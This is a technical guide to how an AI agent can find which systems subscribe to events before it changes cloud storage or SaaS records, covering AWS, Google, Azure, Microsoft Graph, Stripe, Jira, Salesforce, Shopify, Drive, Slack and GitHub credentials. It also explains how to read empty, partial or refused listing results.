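This shows what starts a given function, but an agent about to change a bucket needs to know which functions the bucket's events will start. The agent can't supply the target's ARN because it is still looking for the target.

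`ListRuleNamesByTarget` is useful when someone already suspects a particular system. Suppose a supervisor remembers a function that closes customer records and wants to know whether deleting a contract could start it. The agent can look up the function's rules and test only their patterns. It should also check the bucket's notification configuration, because S3 can start the function directly and the call doesn't return that configuration. An agent that plans to change or delete the function itself can also use the call to find the rules that depend on it.

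### Rules that use CloudTrail records

Turning off a bucket's EventBridge switch doesn't stop every rule. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records API calls, separately sends its records to the default bus. A rule that matches those records can react to a deletion even if the bucket sends nothing to EventBridge, so an agent that finds the switch off should still list the rules.

In these events, `detail-type` is `AWS API Call via CloudTrail`, and `detail` contains the call's name, such as `DeleteObject`, and its parameters. The agent therefore needs a second sample event and should test every pattern against both samples. AWS warns that a service and CloudTrail can each report the same occurrence, so a rule that filters only on the source `aws.s3` could run twice for one deletion.

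Rules that receive events from CloudTrail depend on a trail, the configuration that selects which calls CloudTrail logs. Calls on individual objects are "data events", and AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* states that trails don't log them by default. A rule for deleted objects may therefore go years without running, then start when someone turns on data events for an unrelated audit. A trail's owner can also restrict it to keys with a certain prefix, so it may cover only part of a bucket. An agent can read a trail's settings with CloudTrail's `DescribeTrails` and `GetEventSelectors` calls.

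The rules are often broad. According to AWS's tutorial, a rule created in the EventBridge console matches data events for all buckets in the region by default. A rule that someone built for one bucket can therefore react to events from another.

One `DeleteObjects` call can delete up to 1,000 objects, according to an answer to *Why is the object name missing in CloudTrail logs* on AWS's question forum. CloudTrail used to log only the call itself, without the objects' keys. AWS (2025) announced that CloudTrail now also logs a separate `DeleteObject` event for each object. An old rule for single deletions may therefore run up to 1,000 times after one bulk call.

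The change also affects patterns that filter by key. One AWS example lists `DeleteObjects` among its calls but also requires the key to begin with `feature1/` or `feature2/`. The record of the bulk call has no key, so this pattern probably never matched bulk deletions before the change. The pattern can now match the new records for individual objects, because they have keys.

A CloudTrail trail can log reads of objects as well as changes to them, so a rule may run because an agent read an object. It can also log calls on the bucket itself, including its deletion, for which S3 has no notification type. By default, rules don't match read-only calls about a bucket's settings, so listing subscribers will rarely trigger anything. A rule in the state `ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS` can match those calls, and a security team might use one to watch for this kind of investigation.

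Rules fed by CloudTrail are also less dependable than direct notifications, because AWS's *Amazon Simple Storage Service events* describes delivery to CloudTrail only as "best effort". A match in the test means the rule should run, but an agent shouldn't rely on the rule to finish a job.

### How adding one subscriber can delete the others

Because every write replaces a bucket's whole notification configuration, some of AWS's sample commands can delete subscribers. AWS's *Enabling Amazon EventBridge* gives a command that sends only the EventBridge setting. The command is harmless on a new bucket, but on a bucket that notifies an SNS topic and a Lambda function, it would remove both subscriptions. To fix an overlap error, AWS offers a command that sends an empty configuration, and it states that this removes every subscription. Even so, an agent that searches for the error message and runs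 the suggested command could disconnect several teams' systems while trying to add one subscriber.

The same loss can happen even when nobody calls the API by hand. flexelem (2024) reported a case in *(aws_s3): Enabling EventBridge notifications on an s3 bucket removes existing notification configuration*, issue 29653 of the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK). Engineers use the CDK to describe AWS resources in code, and another service, CloudFormation, then creates or updates those resources in groups called stacks.

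In the issue's example, one stack, `AppStack`, creates a bucket, and another, `OtherStack`, subscribes an SQS queue to uploads of files whose keys begin with `test` and end in `.csv`. After deploying both, flexelem set `eventBridgeEnabled` to true in `AppStack` and deployed again. CloudFormation sent S3 a configuration that contained only the EventBridge setting, and S3 removed the queue's subscription. A contributor closed the issue ten days later in favour of an earlier one, number 29004.

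This case is particularly difficult for a supervisor reviewing an agent's work, because the proposed change is one line that turns a feature on and includes no mention of a deletion. The file that defines the queue stays the same. However, the lost entry's ID contained the name `OtherStack`, so a copy of the old configuration would have shown whose subscription was gone.

Users of other tools have had the same problem. Noobcloud described it in *S3 event notification stack1 overwrite notification stack2*, a post on the forum of HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform. Someone replied that notifications "are whole definitions" and can't be defined in two places. In *Any known issues with adding S3 bucket notifications*, a user of Pulumi, another infrastructure tool, added a fourth notification to a bucket and lost the three already there.

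Reading the configuration first and sending back every entry prevents most of these losses. But the request has no field for the version of the configuration that the agent read, so if two agents read it at the same time and each adds an entry, the second write deletes the first agent's entry, and both agents get a success response. An agent should therefore save a copy before the write, read the configuration again afterwards and compare the two. A company that runs several agents should let only one of them, or one deployment tool, write to a given bucket's configuration.

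Even a correct write to the notification configuration can send messages, because S3 checks SNS and SQS destinations by sending them a test notification. People who subscribe to a topic by email may get one. For Lambda functions, S3 only checks that it has permission to invoke them. If a test message fails, S3 rejects the whole request and keeps the old configuration. An agent that gets this error might drop the failing entry and retry, which would delete someone's subscription.

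Changes to the EventBridge switch also take time to apply. AWS says enabling it takes around five minutes, during which the configuration already shows the switch as on but the bucket's rules may receive nothing. An agent that turns the switch on and immediately starts a large deletion could finish before the first event reaches the bus. AWS gives no figure for turning the switch off, so an agent shouldn't assume that events stop immediately.

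### An invented example: deleting 40,000 objects

Suppose an insurer asks an agent to delete 40,000 scanned letters from the bucket `claims-archive`, which has versioning off. Each deletion will emit `s3:ObjectRemoved:Delete`. The agent reads the notification configuration and finds three things:

- An SNS topic receives `s3:ObjectRemoved:*`, with no filter.
- An SQS queue receives `s3:ObjectCreated:*` for keys that begin with `incoming/`.
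- The EventBridge switch is on.

The queue is irrelevant because it receives only creation events. The topic matches, and `ListSubscriptionsByTopic` returns four subscriptions: a search index, an audit queue, a billing function and the records manager's email address.

The default bus has 12 rules. One is disabled, three run on a schedule, and six fail the pattern test. The other two match, and each has one target. One target is a function that closes claims, and the other is a log.

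| Route | Calculation | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| SNS topic | 40,000 events × 4 subscriptions | 160,000 |
| EventBridge | 40,000 events × 2 rules × 1 target | 80,000 |
| Total | | 240,000 |

The table includes only messages to the systems at the end of each route, not those S3 sends to the topic and the bus. The real total could be a little higher, since S3 occasionally sends duplicates. It would be lower if any of the four SNS subscriptions had its own filter.

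Although the topic has no filter, this configuration doesn't break the ban on overlapping filters, because the topic and the queue cover different event types. A second topic for deleted letters would break it, because the first already matches every key. That is one reason to put four subscriptions behind a single topic. The ban doesn't apply to EventBridge rules, so any number of them can match the same deletion.

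What each receiver does matters more than the total. The log can probably take 40,000 entries without trouble, but the records manager would get 40,000 emails. The function that closes claims is the most dangerous because it may treat a deleted letter as the end of the case. The agent should ask that function's owner before it deletes anything.

If a lifecycle rule deleted the letters instead, the topic's 160,000 deliveries would fall to zero, because its subscription doesn't cover lifecycle deletions. The 80,000 deliveries through EventBridge would remain unless the two rules check the reason for the deletion. The records manager wouldn't get the emails, but the search index would still list 40,000 letters that no longer exist, and the function that closes claims would still run.

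CloudTrail could add to the total. The agent needs 40 bulk calls to delete 40,000 objects at 1,000 per call, and a trail that logs data events for the bucket would record both the 40 calls and the 40,000 individual deletions. A rule that matches both kinds of record and has one target could add 40,040 deliveries.

### Google Cloud Storage and Azure Event Grid

The other two large cloud platforms also let an agent list the subscriptions for stored files, but they attach the list to different resources.

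| Platform | The list belongs to | Permission to read it | What the agent must look up next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Bucket | `s3:GetBucketNotification` | SNS subscriptions, EventBridge rules and targets |
| Google Cloud Storage | Bucket | `storage.buckets.get` | Subscriptions on each Pub/Sub topic |
| Azure Blob Storage | Storage account | `Microsoft.EventGrid/eventSubscriptions/read` | Full webhook addresses, and readers of any queues |

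Google's notification configurations send events to topics in Pub/Sub, its messaging service. As with SNS, the agent needs another call, and permission on the topic, to list the subscribers. Google adds and removes configurations one at a time, so adding one doesn't delete the others. Replacing a file can have a wider effect than on S3, because in a bucket without versioning Google emits a deletion event for the old contents as well as a creation event for the new ones. Google's Eventarc service can also start programs in response to audit log entries, like the rules that use CloudTrail records, and the agent has to list those triggers separately.

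Azure delivers storage events through Event Grid. A storage account holds many containers, the equivalent of buckets, and its event subscriptions can cover all of them. Before changing a container, an agent should list the whole account's subscriptions and read their filters, which can limit a subscription to certain event types and to names with a given beginning or ending. Someone may also have created subscriptions through a "system topic", a separate resource that represents the account's events, so the agent should check that list too. For webhooks, the ordinary list returns only the base of the address. The full address may contain a secret, and reading it takes another call with its own permission.

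## Listing subscriptions on SaaS platforms

A company that uses AWS or GitHub can read most of its subscriber lists if people with the right access make the API calls. On a SaaS platform, the vendor decides which subscriptions anyone can list, so there may be nobody at the company who can read most of them. Many subscribers are apps from other companies, and some vendors let each app see only its own subscriptions.

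The table runs from the most open platform to the least.

| Platform | What companies keep there | Widest list anyone can get | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Mail, calendars, files, chats | Every app's subscriptions, for every user | An app with a Global Administrator signed in |
| Stripe | Payments and customers | The account's own subscriptions | Anyone with the account's secret key |
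| Jira | Tasks and bug reports | Webhooks that administrators manage | An administrator |
| Salesforce | Customer and sales records | Code and automations inside Salesforce | The company's internal users |
| Shopify | Online shops | The calling app's own subscriptions in one shop | That app |
| Google Drive | Files | The calling app's own subscriptions, and no watch channels | That app |
| Slack | Chat messages | None | Nobody |

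The listing calls return results in much the same way, with no indication of what the platform left out. Two entries could mean that the whole company has two subscribers, or that the agent's own app has two and other apps have fifty. The agent has to know beforehand whose subscriptions the call returns.

### Microsoft Graph

Microsoft Graph is the API for data in Microsoft 365. An app can subscribe to a resource such as a user's inbox, and Graph then sends change notifications to the app's URL. `GET /subscriptions` lists these subscriptions, but the results depend on the caller.

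The results depend partly on how the app is acting. With a delegated permission, an app acts on behalf of a user who has signed in. With an application permission, it acts as itself with no user present, as a program that runs overnight would. Microsoft documents four contexts:

| How the app makes the call | Permission | Subscriptions returned |
|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in user | The one it used to create its subscriptions | Created by this app for the signed-in user |
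| As itself | The one it used to create its subscriptions | Created by this app for itself or any user in the directory |
| For a signed-in user who isn't an administrator | Delegated `Subscription.Read.All` | Created by any app for the signed-in user |
| For a signed-in Global Administrator | Delegated `Subscription.Read.All` | Created by any app for any user in the directory |

When an ordinary user lists subscriptions, the results can miss some even if they cover every app. Suppose an agent signed in as Ana edits a SharePoint list, and an app has subscribed to that list on behalf of another user, Ben. The edit will trigger Ben's subscription, but that subscription won't appear in Ana's results.

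An agent that runs unattended can list only its own app's subscriptions, whatever application permissions it has. Listing the rest requires `Subscription.Read.All`, which exists only as a delegated permission, and a Global Administrator has to sign in to use it.

That is the most powerful role in a Microsoft 365 tenant, and few companies would want an agent to hold it. The risk is smaller if the app has no other permissions, since a delegated app can do only what its own permissions and the user's role both allow. A supervisor could set up an app with only `Subscription.Read.All`, have the administrator sign in to it before a large change, and pass the results to the agent.

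Even the administrator's list may have gaps. Microsoft's permissions table marks delegated calls as "not supported" for several resources that span the organization, including call records and all Teams chat messages. A tool that archives every chat for legal reasons would probably subscribe to one of these resources, and its subscription may be visible only to the tool.

Each Graph entry includes the resource, the types of change, the `notificationUrl` and an expiry date. It also includes the IDs of the app and of whoever created the subscription, so a supervisor has someone to ask. GitHub's webhook entries lack these IDs. Graph does not return the `clientState` value, for security reasons.

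Because the call doesn't accept filters, the agent has to fetch every page of results and compare the resources itself. Microsoft's sample entry has the resource `Users`, with no particular user, so an agent that searched the list for one employee's ID would miss it.

### Stripe

On Stripe, an online payment processor, `GET /v1/webhook_endpoints` lists the account's webhook endpoints, each with its URL, status and the event types it receives. Stripe's example uses the account's secret key, which can do far more than read this list, so a supervisor should create a restricted key for the agent.

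An agent can easily get a partial list by mistake. A Stripe account can have 16 webhook endpoints, but the API returns ten per page unless the caller asks for more. Test and live data are also separate, so an agent with a test key gets the test endpoints and may never see the ones that handle real customers.

Stripe can send events to Amazon EventBridge and Azure Event Grid as well as to webhook endpoints. Stripe's *Adds Event Destinations v2 API endpoint* (2024) introduced a newer API that covers both webhooks and EventBridge, so `GET /v2/core/event_destinations` is the better call. The example in Stripe's *List Event Destinations* uses an `include` parameter to request webhook addresses, and an agent that omits it may get entries without addresses.

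Other companies may receive the account's events too. A Connect platform is a business, such as an online marketplace, that manages payments for many other Stripe accounts, called connected accounts. Stripe sends all events on these accounts to the platform's Connect webhooks. Large companies can also group their accounts into an Organization. According to Stripe, an Organization can register destinations that receive events from every account in the group. These destinations belong to the platform or the Organization, so an agent shouldn't expect to find them in the account's own list.

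Stripe's *The Event object* defines the `pending_webhooks` field in an event record as the number of webhooks that Stripe hasn't yet delivered successfully. This number is easy to mistake for a count of subscribers, but it falls as the receiving servers reply, so a zero may mean that nobody subscribed or that every subscriber has already responded. The record also exists only after the change has happened.

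The field can still help an agent that has many records to edit. The agent can edit one record and read the event immediately. If the number is above zero, the change has at least one subscriber, and the agent can stop to investigate before it edits the others. After a change, the agent can use the `delivery_success` filter in Stripe's *List all events* to find events with deliveries that are pending or have failed.

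An agent can infer some past Stripe subscriptions from the account's event history. According to Stripe's *Types of events*, Stripe creates events of the types marked "Selection required" only if at least one webhook has specifically selected that type. A webhook set to receive all events doesn't count. If such an event appears in the history, at least one webhook had selected its type when the event was created.

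Subscribers may react late, because Stripe retries failed deliveries for up to three days. Stripe also waits for a reply to a few types of event before it continues. One is a request for a company to approve a purchase on a card it has issued, so an agent that disables the endpoint receiving these requests could affect whether the company's cards work.

### Jira

Jira is Atlassian's tool for tracking tasks and bugs. `GET /rest/webhooks/1.0/webhook` returns all the admin webhooks in a company's Jira, which people create in the administration pages or through the same API. Atlassian's *Webhooks* guide doesn't name the permission the call requires, but the agent will probably need an administrator's account.

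Apps register their webhooks separately. `GET /rest/api/3/webhook` returns only the calling app's webhooks. According to Atlassian's *Webhooks* reference page, only apps that use OAuth 2.0 or Connect (an older framework that Atlassian is phasing out) can call it, so an administrator can't use it to see what the installed apps receive. Connect apps can also declare webhooks in a descriptor, the file that describes the app to Jira, but Atlassian doesn't mention these webhooks in its description of either list.

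For OAuth apps, the list may be even narrower. In the forum thread *Jira Cloud api handles webhooks inconsistently (potential bug)*, a developer reported that the call returned only the calling user's webhooks, and someone replied that the issue sounded valid and opened a ticket. Atlassian's limits are consistent with the report, since an OAuth app can register five webhooks per user, while a Connect app can register 100 per tenant.

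The entries in the administrators' list need careful reading:

- **An admin webhook with no events can still fire.** Jira lets administrators attach a webhook to a workflow transition, such as moving an issue from "in progress" to "done". Atlassian advises them to deselect all the webhook's events when they do this, because otherwise Jira calls it twice. An agent about to close issues would be wrong to dismiss a webhook because its `events` field is empty.
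- **Filters don't apply to every event.** A filter in Jira's query language can limit a webhook to issues in one project. Jira ignores the filter for events about sprints (planned periods of work) and project versions. A webhook with an empty filter matches issues from all projects.
- **App webhooks expire.** They become inactive 30 days after the app last renewed them, but Jira keeps them for up to three months and the app can renew them in that time. An agent that reads its own app's list should check each `expirationDate`.

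Jira should deliver ordinary webhooks within 30 seconds, but those from a bulk update can take up to 15 minutes. If an agent deletes a whole project, Jira doesn't send an `issue_deleted` webhook for each issue in it, so a reporting system that relies on those webhooks would keep counting the deleted issues.

### Salesforce

Salesforce stores records of customers and sales. Its Change Data Capture feature emits a change event when someone edits a record of a type the company has selected. Companies can also define their own messages, called platform events. An agent can find subscribers to both by querying `EventBusSubscriber`, an object that works like a read-only table. Only the company's internal users can access it, according to Salesforce's *EventBusSubscriber*.

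The object lists Apex triggers, programs written in Salesforce's own language, and the processes and flows that people build without code. `Topic` contains the event, `Name` identifies the subscriber and `Status` shows whether it is running. If the name is just "Process", at least one flow is paused and waiting for the event. An agent that emits that event could resume a task that somebody began weeks ago. Salesforce's Metadata API can also list processes, but it leaves out these paused flows.

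A trigger with the status `Error` has stopped receiving events. After a developer fixes and saves it, it receives only new events, so it never processes edits an agent made while it was stopped. If the trigger keeps two sets of records in sync, they will no longer match.

The list leaves out external programs, which usually receive events through CometD, an older streaming protocol, or Salesforce's newer Pub/Sub API. Salesforce's *Obtain a Platform Event's Subscribers* states that subscribers of both kinds "aren't exposed in the user interface or the API". Even an administrator with every permission can't see them.

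This omission is small, but it matters because a developer at the company can read a trigger's code but may not be able to read an outside program's. An administrator can check which outside apps are allowed to log in to Salesforce, but would then have to ask each app's owner whether it listens to events.

Some code inside Salesforce is also missing from `EventBusSubscriber` because it doesn't subscribe to events. Developers can attach a trigger directly to a type of record, and the trigger runs whenever someone saves a record of that type. The agent can find these triggers by querying the `ApexTrigger` object. Flows can also start when a record changes, so the agent should check for those too.

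### Shopify

Shopify hosts online shops, and most of the software that merchants add to a shop comes from other companies. An app can list webhooks with the `webhookSubscriptions` query, but according to Shopify's *webhook Subscriptions*, the query returns only subscriptions that the current app created through the API for the current shop. If a shop has 20 apps, an agent connected through one of them can't use this query to find the other 19 apps' subscriptions.

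An agent may not even get all of its own app's subscriptions from Shopify's query. Developers can declare webhooks in the app's configuration file, `shopify.app.toml`, and Shopify recommends this method because it takes less maintenance. These webhooks apply to every shop that installs the app, but the query omits them, so an app can receive many events and still get an empty list. The agent needs a copy of the configuration file to find them.

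Merchants can also add webhooks by hand in the shop's settings. The app didn't create those either, so the merchant has to look them up.

The query is mainly useful for spotting loops, because it can show whether the agent's edits will trigger notifications to its own app. Each entry includes any filters and the destination, which can be a web address, a Google Pub/Sub topic or an EventBridge source. For Pub/Sub and EventBridge, the agent has to continue the search on the cloud platform.

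### Google Drive

Apps can follow a file in Google Drive in two ways, and only one of them has a listing call.

The older way is a watch channel. An app calls `watch` on a file, or on all the changes a user can see, and Drive sends notifications to the app's address until the channel expires. Google's *Notifications for resource changes* explains how to create, replace and stop channels, but there is no call to list them. The only methods in the *Drive API . channels* reference are `stop` and one that closes the program's own network connections.

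A file's owner can't stop somebody else's channel either. The `stop` call needs the channel's ID and an ID for the watched resource, which Drive gives to the app that created the channel. If a person created the channel, Drive accepts the call only from that person using the same app.

The agent can still use the file's sharing settings to work out who might be watching, because Drive accepts a watch request only from a user or service account with access to the file. The number of possible watchers is small if the file is shared with three colleagues, but could be in the hundreds if it is open to a whole company.

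The newer Google Workspace Events API now covers Drive, and apps can use it to subscribe to edits, renames, deletions, comments and changes in sharing. When an app calls the `subscriptions.list` method for a signed-in user, the method returns only the subscriptions that the user authorized that app to create, so another app's subscriptions to the same file don't appear.

To list subscriptions, the agent must name at least one event type and can narrow the search to one target. A search narrowed to the file can miss subscribers, because a subscription to a folder or shared drive can include everything inside it, however many levels down. The agent should therefore repeat the search for each folder above the file.

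According to Google's *REST Resource*, these subscriptions expire after at most seven days, or four hours if the notifications include data about the file, although some organizations can extend the four-hour limit to 24 hours. Apps can also renew them. A week-old list is therefore of little use, so the agent should list subscriptions just before the change. Each subscription delivers its events to a Pub/Sub topic, which may have several subscribers.

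### Slack

Slack documents no API call for listing the apps that receive events from a workspace. Each app chooses its own event types, as Slack's *Events API* describes. It receives events either at a web address or through Socket Mode, in which the app keeps a connection to Slack open and has no public address to find.

The call closest to listing subscribers is Slack's *apps.event.authorizations.list method*, which returns the installations of an app that can see a given event. It covers only the caller's own app and needs a token that represents that app. It also requires an `event_context`, a value that comes with events the app has already received, so it can't be used before a change. A workspace administrator can review the installed apps and their permissions to see which apps could receive a message, but not which ones subscribe.

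### Editing 500 customers on three platforms

Suppose a furniture retailer asks an agent to correct the postcodes of 500 customers. Each customer has a record in Shopify, Salesforce and Stripe, and the agent will edit all three. Before making the edits, it queries each platform for the systems that receive customer updates.

In Salesforce, it adapts a query from Salesforce's *Obtain Apex Trigger Subscribers*:

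```sql
SELECT Name, Topic, Type, Status
FROM EventBusSubscriber
WHERE Topic = 'ContactChangeEvent'
```

The query returns one trigger, which assigns customers to delivery regions. Shopify returns an empty list. Stripe returns two webhook endpoints, but one receives only payment events, so the only relevant endpoint is the accounting system's.

| Platform | Subscribers the agent found | Subscribers missing from the answer | Why they are missing |
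|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Delivery-region trigger | Data warehouse | It connects through the Pub/Sub API |
| Shopify | None | Email marketing app, Salesforce connector | Other apps created the subscriptions |
| Stripe | Accounting system | Parent company's fraud checks | The Organization registered the destination |

The agent has found two of the six subscribers. If it counted only those two, it would expect 500 edits to trigger about 1,000 notifications, but the real number could reach 3,000.

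The Salesforce connector could raise the number. It copies customer changes from Shopify to Salesforce, so when the agent corrects a postcode in Shopify, the Salesforce record changes too. If the agent then saves its own correction in Salesforce, perhaps with the postcode spaced differently, the delivery-region trigger could process the same customer twice. If the agent had known about the connector, it could have edited only the Shopify records.

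The supervisor needs a different person's help for each platform. On Stripe, someone who manages the parent company's Organization can look up its destinations. The shop's owner can check which Shopify apps are installed and ask their vendors whether the apps receive customer updates. For Salesforce, an administrator can identify the outside programs that log in, and the data team can confirm that the warehouse reads contact changes. A more powerful Shopify or Salesforce credential would not have let the agent list any of the missing subscribers.

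## What the agent's credential can see, and how to read an empty answer

Shopify gave the furniture retailer's agent an empty list because other apps had created the subscriptions, but the agent would have received the same answer if nobody had subscribed. A request to the wrong AWS region can also return an empty list, and in June 2022 Microsoft Graph returned empty lists to developers who knew their subscriptions were live. To interpret an answer, the agent or its supervisor has to know which subscriptions the credential gives permission to list and whether the call worked properly.

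### Credentials that can edit more than they can list

Many coding agents run inside GitHub Actions, where each job gets a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, whose permissions can be set in the workflow file. An older GitHub list has twelve permissions, for things like code, issues and deployments, but none for webhooks or repository administration. GitHub (2026) has since added one for Dependabot alerts, which doesn't cover webhooks either. A job with `contents: write` can therefore push code and trigger the repository's webhooks, but no setting in the workflow file will let it list them. The token also can't list organization webhooks, because it works only on the workflow's own repository, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*.

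Some job tokens have write access that nobody chose to give them. If a workflow doesn't set permissions, its token gets the repository's default, which GitHub says is read-write for organizations and repositories created before February 2023. According to GitHub, a supervisor can find the permissions a token had in the "Set up job" section of the run's log. For anything the job token can't do, GitHub suggests creating a GitHub App and generating a token from it inside the workflow, or storing a personal token as a secret.

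A fine-grained personal token can list webhooks if the person who created it selected the webhook permission and is an administrator. Each of these tokens is tied to one resource owner, so a token made for a developer's personal account can't list an organization's webhooks, whatever permissions it has. Older classic tokens have broader permissions. According to GitHub, the `repo` scope, which lets a token push to private repositories, is also enough to read a repository webhook's configuration. An agent with an administrator's classic token may therefore see subscribers that it would miss with a newer, safer token.

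GitHub Apps use two kinds of token. With an installation token, the app acts as itself, and only its own permissions count. With a user access token, the app acts for a person, and GitHub allows a request only if both the app and the person have permission. The same agent might therefore list webhooks in a nightly run that uses an installation token, then fail the next morning when a developer without administrator rights starts it with a user access token. Permissions can also differ between customers. If an agent's vendor adds webhook access to its app, each account's owner has to approve the change, and the installation keeps its old permissions until then.

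On AWS, the agent usually works under a role whose policies determine what it can do. AWS's ready-made policies are mostly divided by service. `AmazonS3FullAccess` allows an agent to delete objects and read the notification configuration but doesn't cover EventBridge or SNS, so the agent could see that EventBridge is turned on for a bucket but couldn't list the rules. `AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess` has the same gap. The much broader `ReadOnlyAccess` policy covers the listing calls in all these services, but it also lets the agent read every object in the account's buckets. A short custom policy is better. It could allow `s3:GetBucketNotification`, `events:ListEventBuses`, `events:ListRules`, `events:ListTargetsByRule`, `events:TestEventPattern` and `sns:ListSubscriptionsByTopic`, none of which lets the agent read a stored file.

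Microsoft Graph has the same mismatch. An agent with an application permission to edit calendars can change any employee's calendar but can list only its own app's subscriptions. With a delegated permission, the list usually omits other users' subscriptions to a shared resource.

All of these credentials can change a resource whose subscribers they cannot list. They differ in what it would take to close the gap.

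| Credential | What the agent would need to list the subscribers too |
|---|---|
| GitHub Actions job token | A second token, because this one can never list webhooks |
| Fine-grained personal token | The webhook permission, an owner who is an administrator, and the right resource owner |
| Classic personal token | An owner who is an administrator, plus `admin:org_hook` for organization webhooks |
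| GitHub App installation token | Webhook access that the account's owner has approved |
| GitHub App user access token | Webhook access for both the app and the person |
| OAuth app token | Somebody else's credential, at least for organization webhooks that the app didn't create |
| AWS role | Read permissions in every service that the events pass through |
| Microsoft Graph, delegated | `Subscription.Read.All` and a Global Administrator who signs in |
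| Microsoft Graph, application | A delegated sign-in by a Global Administrator |

### When the tool itself is missing

Agents often reach a platform through a tool server instead of calling the platform's API directly. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which the server offers named tools and the agent chooses among them. If the server has no tool for listing webhooks, the agent can't list them through it, even with an administrator's token.

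Version 1.4.0 of GitHub's official MCP server, released in June, has tools to push files, delete a file and merge a pull request, but none to list webhooks or installed apps (GitHub, 2026). The names `list_notifications` and `manage_repository_notification_subscription` are misleading, because these tools deal with the notifications that GitHub sends to people. The agent can still read workflow files with `get_file_contents`. GitHub has since released newer versions, and a supervisor can run `github-mcp-server tool-search "webhook"` to check whether the installed one has a suitable tool.

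An operator can also remove tools. GitHub (2025) introduced a setting that loads only the tools an operator names, or five default groups if the operator names none. With a classic token, the server also checks the token's scopes at startup and hides every tool they don't cover (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, the server shows all the tools, and the API refuses the calls that the token doesn't permit. Hiding tools prevents pointless errors, but an error is useful when an agent is looking for subscribers, because the agent can report the refusal. If the listing tool is hidden, the agent may not realize that there was a list to read.

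AWS's API MCP Server, by contrast, has a `call_aws` tool that runs AWS command-line commands, so the agent can make any listing call that its role permits. Some business software vendors offer a dedicated tool for listing subscriptions. Probo's *Webhooks MCP tools*, for example, includes `listWebhookSubscriptions`, a read-only tool that returns all of an organization's webhook subscriptions.

An agent that can run shell commands could work around a missing tool by calling GitHub's API directly with its token. It should ask first, because the operator may have limited its tools on purpose. It is often simpler for the supervisor to call the API and give the agent the result.

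### Four results of a listing call

Every listing call ends in one of four results, and the agent should record which one it got.

| Result | Example | What the agent learns if it sees no entries |
|---|---|---|
| A list complete for its level | A repository administrator lists the repository's webhooks | There are no webhooks at that level |
| The caller's own subscriptions | A Shopify app lists its webhooks | The app has none, but other apps may |
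| A refusal | A job token requests a repository's webhooks | Nothing |
| An unusable answer | An agent lists EventBridge rules in the wrong region | Nothing |

An agent can rely on an empty answer from S3. If a bucket has no notifications, AWS returns an empty `NotificationConfiguration` element, whereas a caller without permission gets an error. The empty element means that the bucket sends nothing directly to SNS, SQS or Lambda and that its EventBridge switch is off, but the agent still has to look for rules that use CloudTrail records. If the request includes the expected owner's account number, AWS rejects the call when the bucket belongs to another account, which protects an agent that has the bucket's name slightly wrong. The call doesn't work on directory buckets, a special type that S3 offers for fast access, so an error there doesn't mean that the agent lacks permission, and it leaves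 open whether the bucket has subscribers.

A complete list of subscriptions looks the same as one limited to the caller's own, so whoever sets up the agent should record which kind the platform returns for each call and credential.

Listing the subscribers affected by one change usually takes several calls, so the agent may have to report a complete list for the repository and say that its request for the organization's list was refused.

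### Telling a refusal from a mistake

GitHub's refusals are hard to recognize. When a caller lacks access to a private resource, GitHub returns 404 ("not found") instead of 403 ("forbidden") to avoid confirming that the resource exists. A 404 can also mean that the URL has a trailing slash, that a slash inside a parameter isn't encoded, or that the endpoint doesn't support the request's method.

Commercial software can also have trouble distinguishing missing access from a missing endpoint. Fivetran, a service that copies data between business systems, shows some customers the message "Lack of access / Endpoint not found" when it can't connect to their GitHub webhooks. The first step on Fivetran's *Error* page is to check that the GitHub account is active and has four scopes, two of them for webhooks.

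An agent can narrow down the cause of a 404 by requesting the repository's record with the same token. If GitHub returns the record, the owner and repository names are right. The agent can then check the method and the rest of the URL against GitHub's reference page, and if they match, it should treat the 404 as a refusal. If the request for the record also returns a 404, the name may be wrong or the token may have no access to the repository, and the agent should treat the answer as unusable until it finds out which. The agent should not use the common code that turns every 404 into an empty list, because that code reports "no webhooks" to callers who weren't allowed to see them.

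A 403 from GitHub can mean that an app lacks a permission or that the caller has made too many requests. If the `x-ratelimit-remaining` header is 0, the agent should wait until the time given in `x-ratelimit-reset` and try again. The `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions` header lists the permissions that an app or fine-grained token needs for the call, so the agent can tell an administrator what is missing.

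### Wrong answers with a success code

The harder cases are calls that succeed but return the wrong list. Suppose an organization on GitHub has 34 webhooks and only the last two subscribe to `push`. An agent that reads only the first page, which holds 30 webhooks by default, finds no match, and its report of "no subscribers" looks the same as a correct one.

A supervisor should therefore suspect that a list of exactly 30 webhooks on GitHub, or exactly 100 rules on EventBridge, is incomplete. The agent should keep requesting pages until GitHub's `link` header has no next page or EventBridge's response has no `NextToken`. AWS's command-line tool fetches further pages automatically unless the user turns this off, but a program that calls the API directly has to request them itself.

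An app's installation can also shorten a list. If an organization has given an app access to only some repositories, the app's request for all the organization's repositories returns just those. An agent that checks each listed repository for webhooks pointing at an old server would skip the rest without getting an error.

On EventBridge, an agent can also search the wrong bus. If a rule forwards deletion events to a bus called `records` and the agent then lists rules without naming that bus, it gets the default bus's rules again and may treat the search as complete. The agent can catch this mistake by checking the `EventBusName` of each rule in the response.

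A wrong region is harder to notice because the list it returns is often empty. An agent whose tools default to `us-east-1` can ask for the rules, get none, and never learn that the bucket and its rules are in Ireland. The agent can first look up the bucket's region with `GetBucketLocation`. If that call returns an empty value, the bucket is in `us-east-1`.

### When Microsoft Graph returned empty lists

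An agent can do all of this correctly and still get a wrong answer if the platform has a fault. On 13 June 2022, Prioste reported in *Graph Api Subscription List Empty* (2022) that `GET /subscriptions` always came back empty, although requesting a single subscription by its ID worked. A Microsoft support moderator reproduced the problem less than two hours later and raised a bug. Two days after that, Aboge, a Microsoft employee, reported the same problem in *The subscription endpoint returns an empty array even after adding subscriptions* (2022), having confirmed that the missing subscriptions were active.

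In some cases the subscriptions were there but many pages further on. One developer in Prioste's thread advised paging through the results, saying the subscriptions would eventually appear after around 30 empty pages. In the same thread, Rin (2022) followed more than 50 next-page links and found some old subscriptions but not the latest. On 24 June, eleven days after the first report, the moderator got correct results again.

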